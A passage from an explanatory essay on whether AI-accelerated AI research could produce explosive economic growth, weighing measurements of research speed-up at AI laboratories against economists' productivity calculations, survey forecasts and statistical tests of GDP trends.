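| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, another study | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, another study | 10-fold | 2.1 |

*Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The last column assumes that research effort triples every year.*

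Effort in this calculation includes both people and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. Suppose labor and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is one. If AI multiplies the labor while computing power for experiments stays fixed, an *r* of 1 for all inputs falls to 0.5 for labor alone.

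More researchers might make up for scarce computing power by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far this is possible from changes in the price of labor relative to computing power, but their findings were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

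### How much of the research does AI do?

The laboratories' own figures show that AI does far more of the work than it did a year ago. The first two rows of the table are Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues. The third row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the fourth from an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
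|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

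Results vary widely between the kinds of work in OpenAI's average. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. It overstates what agents could do across all research if researchers keep their hardest problems for themselves, and it understates the progress since March if they hand over harder problems as the agents improve.

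With a completion rate of 46%, agents speed up research by much less than a factor of two, because people still have to check every result and redo the failures. Suppose agents attempt a hundred three-hour tasks, and a researcher needs half an hour to check each result. Checking takes 50 hours and redoing the 54 failures takes 162, so people spend 212 hours on work that used to take 300. They get through these tasks about 40% faster, but the rest of their work takes as long as before.

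Measures of activity track progress even less closely. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August, but they caution that such a figure does not estimate research effort or *r*. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while engineers estimated that their own productivity rose about fourfold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also finds rapid gains in public models, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

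Weak links can limit research as well as production. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Even with unlimited AI labor, the most research that a given number of people can produce is then

(1 / (1 − share))<sup>2.56</sup>

times what they could produce alone, where "share" is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. The limit is about 2 times when AI can do a quarter of the tasks, 6 times at half and 370 times at 90%. Making existing models cheaper therefore stops helping at some point, unless new models can also do more kinds of work.

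### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

The closest look at progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

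METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

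Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies'. Anthropic may also have been catching up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted, when discussing an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores, that the company had previously lagged on the index.

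Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration rests partly on that material. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the speed-up. They also think that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

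A speed-up of this size has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI, the research organization that developed the original index, finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI also finds that since September 2024 the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. A new training method was enough to produce that jump. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the recent speed-up at Anthropic is in addition to that earlier one.

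In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, believes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

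### Is AI's help strong enough to sustain the loop?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates the gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each used to contribute half of all progress. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding algorithms, tripling that pace without extra experiments takes nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra estimates a gain of roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

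A tenfold gain would be surprising if the work left to people is a serious bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.61, a gain that large would require AI to be able to do at least 59% of research tasks. In August, Anthropic put the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision at 26%, although AI also helps with much of the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how large the gain would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. In their data, one more point on the capabilities index takes about 15% more training compute, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms. If *r* is 1 for research effort as a whole, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without other inputs growing.

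Cunningham and colleagues then compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, which works out to about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high.

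By the same arithmetic, the 16 points would have needed to bring an almost twelvefold gain, about what Anthropic staff now report from internal models. Those models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain per point may still be below 15%. Self-reports are also poor evidence for a calculation this sensitive. A 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. The safest reading is that the loop was too weak to sustain itself in the period Cunningham and colleagues studied and has since strengthened.

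### Could higher spending produce the same data?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from the doubling puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. But faster progress alone cannot show that *r* is above one, because companies can also speed up progress by spending more.

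Suppose research effort used to triple every year and now grows ninefold a year, because a company hires more people, runs more experiments and pays for more AI agents. The exponential growth rate of effort has doubled, so the speed of progress eventually doubles too, whether *r* is 0.5 or 1.5. The value of *r* makes a difference only when spending stops growing. If AI does all the research by then, progress keeps accelerating if *r* is 1.5 and fades if it is 0.5.

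Spending on research has risen very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Udinmwen puts the bills of OpenAI's heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories has been growing two- to threefold a year.

METR's finding about training compute rules out only part of this explanation, because running agents and experiments takes computing power beyond what is used for training. Even the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI depends on spending on chips, since each agent needs them to run. If AI companies paid for the chips out of revenue from better models, this would be the economic feedback in the four-sector model. At present they rely largely on outside investors, so the funding could stop growing while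 the models were still improving.

Todd considered a similar explanation for the earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. The company's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. An unusually big training run brings forward gains that would otherwise have come later, and a company cannot repeat such an increase every few months. Todd also considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to start a feedback loop, but did not think it had.

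### From laboratories to GDP

Faster progress on well-specified tasks may also take a long time to reach the wider economy. Chan and colleagues expect slower progress in fields such as biology, where checking a model's answer may mean waiting for a laboratory experiment. They add that supply chains and regulatory approval could hold back new technology, however capable AI becomes.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

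## Why do the Dallas Fed and most economists give these scenarios little weight?

Most economists, like those executives, expect AI to raise productivity without changing long-run growth very much. Wynne and Derr took this view in June 2025, when they drew the red line but gave it little weight. Their article contains no model of growth, but it does give reasons for this view.

### Wynne and Derr's reasons

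Wynne and Derr start from the steady trend in US GDP per capita. Growth stayed close to that trend through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of technologies that people at the time considered at least as important as AI seems today.

They then look at how many firms use AI. Most surveys put the share between 10% and 50%, with a clear upward trend. The estimates vary widely partly because the questions and respondents differ between surveys. They are also a poor guide to how much work AI does, since a firm may count as a user if one employee translates letters with a chatbot. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for only 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Such low use can support either side, because it helps explain why AI has had little effect on national output so far but also leaves more room for gains later.

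Wynne and Derr accept that AI makes many workers more productive, especially in programming, translation and writing. But they distinguish a one-time gain from lasting faster growth. If AI makes the average worker 15% more productive and takes ten years to spread through the economy, productivity growth is about 1.4 percentage points higher for those ten years. After that, output stays 15% higher than it would have been without AI, but growth returns to its old rate. Growth stays high only if AI keeps adding new gains every year, for example by speeding up the discovery of ideas.

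In mid-2025 there was little hard evidence that AI was speeding up the discovery of new ideas. Wynne and Derr mention the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two Google DeepMind researchers for an AI model that predicts protein structures. They also mention Google's AI "co-scientist" and media reports about drug research, which they call anecdotal. That is fair, because a list of successes doesn't show how much faster the whole economy is finding new ideas.

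There is now much better evidence that AI can make discoveries. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). But a theorem may take decades to affect production, if it ever does, so even this is weak evidence of faster productivity growth.

None of these reasons explains why the green line uses a boost of 0.3 points a year, which is the bottom of Goldman Sachs's range and a fifth of the median. Wynne and Derr write that the median would have "a remarkable impact", but they don't say why they prefer the bottom of the range. They point out that the range applies to the decade after AI comes into widespread use, which may not have begun, but a later start would delay the boost without making it smaller. They therefore justify expecting ordinary long-run growth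 better than they justify choosing 0.3 points.

### How economists calculate a modest gain

Many modest forecasts come from a short calculation. The best-known version is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose paper first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. If a task accounts for 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.5%. For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

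TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks where using AI pays × saving in labor costs × labor share

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the formula Acemoglu used and got a result ten times as large. (Philippe Aghion also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the source of much of the theory of growth explosions.) MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column of the table shows how Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year rises as Aghion and Bunel's inputs replace his one at a time.

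| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Yearly TFP gain after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.68 |

*Gains in percentage points. Each row also includes the changes above it.*

Acemoglu's four inputs multiply to 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's multiply to 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year.

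The share of tasks that AI can affect makes the biggest difference. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of which tasks a language model could greatly speed up, and Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from one of the abilities that different jobs require. The second study counts tasks without weighting them by value, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that those tasks make up a similar share of GDP.

For the second input, both estimates start from research on computer vision. At the prices of the time, AI would have paid for itself in only 23% of the visual tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel point out that using that figure for a whole decade assumes AI won't get any cheaper. This is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs, because computing has been getting cheaper for a long time. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the share rises to about 50% after ten years, the figure Aghion and Bunel use. If costs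 halve every year, it rises to about 80%.

The estimated savings come from experiments with early AI tools. Acemoglu averages a 14% productivity gain among customer service workers and a 40% gain among analysts. Aghion and Bunel note that the customer service gain grew to about 25% after a few months, and they add an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. Both papers treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in labor costs, which can overstate the saving, because a worker who produces 40% more in an hour costs only 29% less per unit of output.

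Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year across the inputs they consider plausible. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

A similar calculation can give a large gain under different assumptions. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues assumes, much as Acemoglu does, that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that people use it for 20% of the work in those tasks. The MIT Stone Center converts the result to a TFP gain of 0.12 percentage points a year. The extreme scenario raises the two shares to 50% and 60% and assumes much larger savings, which increases the gain to 2.1 points a year. Economists using the same method can therefore disagree by a factor of almost 20 about annual TFP gains over the next few years.

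Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by analogy with electricity and computers. Labor productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points higher in the 1920s, when factories adopted electricity, than before the First World War. In the United States it was 0.8 points higher from 1996 to 2007, during the computer boom, than in the decade before. Both boosts were temporary, and growth afterwards fell below its earlier rate. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to production to be temporary too.

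Their account of electricity explains why such gains can take decades to arrive. Early electrified factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, where one long shaft drove all the machines. Firms could rearrange the machines into assembly lines only when each machine had its own small motor. This is a reason to expect a delay with AI too, but an estimate by analogy provides little evidence about a singularity, because it assumes that AI will resemble technologies that never caused one.

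### What the formula leaves out

Suppose AI could do every task, was always profitable to use, and made labor completely free. The first three inputs would all be 100%, and the formula would give a gain equal to the labor share, 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. The formula therefore cannot produce explosive growth, however optimistic the inputs.

In the growth models, a fully automated economy like that keeps growing long after the initial saving, because machines build more machines. The formula leaves out this feedback. It adds up savings on a fixed list of tasks and is accurate only when those savings are small compared with the whole economy. It can reasonably be used to estimate what current AI might do in ten years, but it can't be used to test whether growth will explode.

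Aghion and Bunel also deliberately exclude automated research from their estimate, which they say may make it a lower bound. They compare AI to the invention of calculus, which opened up new areas of physics, and to better lenses, which revealed microorganisms. Such tools could raise the growth rate permanently, but they consider the size and timing of the effect very uncertain. For example, AI may suggest millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

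The formula also omits two things that matter even without a growth explosion. The first is the extra investment that higher productivity brings. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, TFP is 0.7% higher by 2030 but GDP is 1.6% higher. The second is the value of anything new, because the formula includes only savings on work that people already do. A similar calculation in 1900 would have included the savings from replacing gas and candles with electric light, but not the value of refrigerators.

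The estimate could also be too high. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large companies already control the data and computing power that AI needs. Similar firms helped raise productivity during the computer boom and only later became so dominant that they discouraged new competitors, but in AI they are dominant from the start.

### What do economists expect if AI becomes extremely capable?

Many economists accept that AI will improve very quickly but expect little change in growth. Conversable Economist, for instance, expects the effect to be modest for a decade or two because of weak links. It suggests that better health may matter more than faster growth.

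The best evidence of what economists as a group think is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Like the Dallas Fed chart, it presents its authors' views, not the Federal Reserve's. Its authors include Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, who have worked on models of explosive growth.

A survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 forecasters with very accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Typical forecasts from government agencies and businesses are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

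These figures are for total GDP, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.9% trend in GDP per capita. If the population grew by 0.7% a year, as it did in the 2010s, GDP growth of 2.5% would mean growth of about 1.8% per person. With a constant population, it would mean 2.5% per person.

On average, the respondents thought AI would probably make at least moderate progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, describes the scenarios they considered. In the moderate one, AI in 2030 can finish programming tasks that would take a person five days, and robots can do basic household work. In the rapid one, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. Economists on average gave moderate progress a 47% chance and rapid progress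 a 14% chance, for a total of 61%. The AI experts' total was 62%.

Even with rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050. That would make the economy about 25% larger by then than 2.5% growth would. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives 5.3% as the AI experts' median for the same case. Karger and colleagues report that experts in general expected around 4%.

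Economists were very uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario. Their 80% interval for 2050 ran from 1.0% to 7.0%, which leaves a 10% chance of higher growth. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030 gives a 1.4% chance that such progress happens and leads to growth above 7% in 2050. This estimate is rough and leaves out the possibility that AI becomes as capable a few years later, but it still shows how unlikely the typical economist considers double-digit growth.

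The economists gave several reasons for their forecasts:

- People remain a bottleneck in many industries, and businesses take years to adopt new tools.
- Power plants, data centers and factories for robots take a long time to build.
- An aging population, lower immigration and trade wars will slow growth.
- No developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.
- In an extreme case, war, social unrest or a mass exit from the workforce could reduce output.

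The forecasts for the rapid scenario are nevertheless hard to reconcile with the growth models. If robots could do nearly all factory work by 2030, they would have had two decades by 2050 to build more factories. Growth could then be as low as 3.5% only if other obstacles remained very strong, such as services that machines can't provide or a shortage of land and materials. They might, but the lack of a precedent is weak evidence that they would, because no economy has ever had such robots.

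### Why don't the two sides persuade each other?

Faster AI progress would settle little of the disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's finding that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts lies between the AI scenarios. The rest lies within each scenario, because people who imagine the same AI systems expect very different economic effects.

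If we treat the median forecasts as averages, the economists' 2.5% growth forecast combines a 14% chance of rapid progress, with 3.5% growth, and an 86% chance of slower growth of about 2.3%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would increase their forecast to only about 2.9%. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, they would forecast 3.5%.

Discussion hasn't done much to resolve the disagreement either. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 strong forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The forecasters' median was 5% and the experts' was 25%. Participants read each other's arguments, and the organizers rewarded them for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25%, and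 the forecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.

In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent between 20 and 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's case in a way that side would accept. Their forecasts did not converge. In the Asterisk essay, a sceptic who has argued about explosive growth for years concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. An economist who has studied 150 years of steady growth and an engineer who has watched AI improve every few months start from very different experiences.

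Growth models often can't settle whether growth will be ordinary or explosive, because the result depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. This is a good reason for both sides to be less certain, but it doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between them.

### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

In September 2026, Moll and Imas made one of the most careful arguments for an outcome in between. They think AI's abilities are already exploding and agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer their baseline of 4% to 5% growth as a reasonable expectation, not a forecast.

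They begin by advising readers to decide how rich they expect people to be in 15 years, and only then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Growth also can't jump overnight. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, becoming twice as rich within 15 years would take about 6% a year for the remaining ten.

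The exercise is useful because enormous changes can look small when expressed as growth rates. But people tend to find future incomes more plausible when they are close to what they already know. Most Japanese in 1945 would probably have thought it absurd that people could become 2.8 times as rich in 15 years, which is what happens at the roughly 7% annual growth Japan achieved after the war.

Moll and Imas then list five assumptions that, in their view, must all hold for double-digit growth:

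1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy a great deal of economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

Double-digit growth looks unlikely if it requires all five conditions, even if each is fairly plausible. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. But they are not independent, since automated research, for instance, would also make fast automation more likely.

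The fifth assumption may not be necessary, because in Binder's calculation a fully automated economy doubles its physical output in about a year without any technical progress. The first assumption seems much harder to drop.

The third is about demand. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an economy built on mass markets must decline under full automation because workers are also its customers. But the money once paid in wages would go to the owners of machines, who could spend it or invest it in more machines. If they did neither, output could fall for a while, even though factories could produce more than ever. Taxes and benefits could also return some of the income to people without jobs.

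### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has also bet on slower growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August 2026 bet on whether US real GDP per capita will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Moll will pay $40,000 if it does, and the philosopher William MacAskill will pay $10,000 if it doesn't. Three other people made similar bets at the same odds, bringing the total to $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

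The rules compare each quarter's GDP per capita with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession can't win the bet. They count only people as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth makes money on average if its chance is above 20%, and betting against it makes money if the chance is lower. The odds are only a rough guide to what the participants believe, because money may be worth less to them if everyone has suddenly become much richer, which makes fast growth less attractive to bet on. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because any winnings will go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

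The bet's outcome won't settle everything, because Moll would win if growth reached 12% in 2033, even though the baseline of 4% to 5% would have been far too low.

### What do people at AI companies predict?

Dario Amodei's prediction of 10% to 15% growth a year is well below some others from the industry. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100% a year, but the phrase could also mean doublings that are more than a year apart. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of about 15% a year.

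Jack Clark of Anthropic has suggested that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, a prospect he called outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). US GDP is now a little over $30 trillion, and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would raise it to roughly Clark's figure. Neither Clark nor Korinek and colleagues present such growth as the most likely outcome.

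Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, makes bolder and more immediate forecasts. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* mentions his prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he guessed AI would raise US growth from about 2% to about 4% in 2027, "maybe even more". Growth of 4% would be unusually fast, but the US has grown faster before.

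People at AI companies have a financial interest in high growth forecasts. Their companies need enormous sums for chips and data centers, and investors are more willing to invest if they expect AI to transform the whole economy. Many employees also own shares. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning as one possible explanation for these forecasts, but they put more weight on the innocent explanation that people may generalize from what they see around them. Someone whose own work has changed completely in a year may not realize how little has changed in a hospital or on a building site.

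AI companies test new models months before the public can use them, so their leaders should be better than outsiders at predicting what AI will soon be able to do. They have no similar advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals will reorganize or governments will approve power plants. Their forecasts of AI abilities therefore deserve more weight than their forecasts of GDP.

### How much does the missing evidence count against a singularity?

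Wynne and Derr were right that little evidence pointed to the red line in 2025. That lack of evidence would be a strong reason to doubt a growth explosion that should already be visible, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt one that would begin later.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a growth explosion that starts in the 2040s, and thinks that economic statistics in 2026 would look ordinary 95% of the time even if one were coming. Ordinary statistics should then lower that chance only to about 9.5%. If they instead give a 10% chance to an explosion that starts by 2030, and think the statistics would still look ordinary only 50% of the time this close to it, the same statistics should lower the chance to about 5%.

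Productivity data have become slightly more favorable since Wynne and Derr wrote, but Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, still sees only small and debatable signs that AI is raising productivity. Economists who expect modest gains predicted this, but someone who expects a growth explosion after 2035 could have predicted it too.

If statistics would look ordinary whether or not a singularity is coming, then ordinary statistics don't support the view that one is coming either. People who expect a singularity need other evidence, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development. Wynne and Derr did not look at such measurements, and most of the useful ones did not exist in June 2025.

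### Have forecasters been too cautious?

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened, and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

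Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median estimate in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

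Forecasts for a shorter period were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The median for a test of simple computer tasks was 60%, compared with an actual 72.6%, and forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. These forecasts were mostly too low, which suggests that the 14% chance economists gave to rapid progress by 2030 may be too low as well, especially as their survey ended before most of the advances of 2026.

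Todd notes, however, that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Although AI's abilities have grown faster than almost anyone predicted, GDP has grown about as economists expected. This gives some support to the economists' view that better AI doesn't quickly lead to faster growth.

This test is limited because people still use AI for only a small part of their work. By the measure Todd uses, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That was more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected, but far too little for us to learn what would happen if machines did most work tasks.

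## What evidence would justify expecting accelerating growth?

Evidence supports accelerating growth to the extent that it is more likely to appear if growth is going to accelerate than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives accelerating growth a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then sees evidence that is ten times more likely if growth is going to accelerate than if it isn't. The odds become 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%, so they should still think acceleration is unlikely.

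People who start with different beliefs end up in different places, even if they agree about what the evidence means.

| Chance at the start | After one piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

*Each piece of evidence is independent and ten times likelier if growth is going to accelerate.*

Two people who start at 1% and 20% are 19 percentage points apart, and one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten leaves them 62 points apart. More evidence would eventually bring them together, but a single good study can leave two reasonable people disagreeing more than before. They may also disagree about whether the evidence justifies a factor of ten. If AI writes most of a laboratory's code, an engineer may consider that a strong sign of accelerating growth, while an economist who expects weak links to hold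 research back would expect to see it whether or not growth accelerates.

Several signs of acceleration count fully as separate evidence only if they are independent. A boom in data centers can raise GDP, interest rates and computing's share of spending together, whether or not anyone finds a good use for the data centers. If each of these signs is three times more likely under acceleration than without it, treating the three as independent would raise a 1% chance of acceleration to 21%. If they all come from the same boom, they count as little more than one sign, which would raise that chance to 3%.

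### How long would GDP take to reveal a faster trend?

GDP growth varies so much from year to year that a change in its average takes a long time to show. The time needed is roughly:

years = (1.64 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of yearly growth / rise in average growth)²

The 1.64 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, a rise in growth from 2% to 4% takes about six years to detect. A rise to 2.5% takes about a century, because a change one quarter as large takes 16 times as long to detect.

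The actual standard deviation has been about 2.3 points since 1948 and 1.7 since 1985, according to a rough calculation from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's yearly figures for real GDP per capita.

| Growth rises from 2% to | Standard deviation 1.7 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| 3% | 18 | 25 | 33 |
| 4% | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 5% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

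*Approximate number of years needed to detect the change.*

Such a test could not detect the green path on the Dallas Fed chart. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the path's boost of 0.3 points would take about 275 years to detect, but the boost lasts only ten years. Even Goldman Sachs's median boost of 1.5 points would take 11 years to detect.

A gradual acceleration is also hard to detect. If the growth rate started at 2% and doubled every 25 years, as in a Type I explosion, even a statistician who knew the exact shape of the acceleration would need about 24 years to distinguish it from constant growth. By then, the growth rate would be almost 4%.

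These figures are optimistic because they assume that we know the old growth rate and when the change began. In practice, people often choose the starting date after seeing a few good years, which makes a false alarm more likely. Similarly, someone who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

### How soon could someone inside a laboratory tell?

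Data on AI research could reveal an explosion earlier than GDP data would. Li and colleagues calculated how much earlier, under ideal conditions, in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the October 2026 paper that also calculated a singularity after 19 months. In their model, software improves in separate steps, each of which raises its quality, *A*, by the same percentage. The wait for each step is random, and steps arrive at a rate proportional to *A*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is λ − β, the growth exponent. If ε is positive, the average wait keeps getting shorter and progress explodes, while if ε is zero, the average wait stays the same and growth is exponential.

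An observer records the waits and has to decide which of the two is happening, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The number of improvements the observer needs to see is approximately:

3.19 / ℓ<sup>2/3</sup>, where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + size of each improvement)

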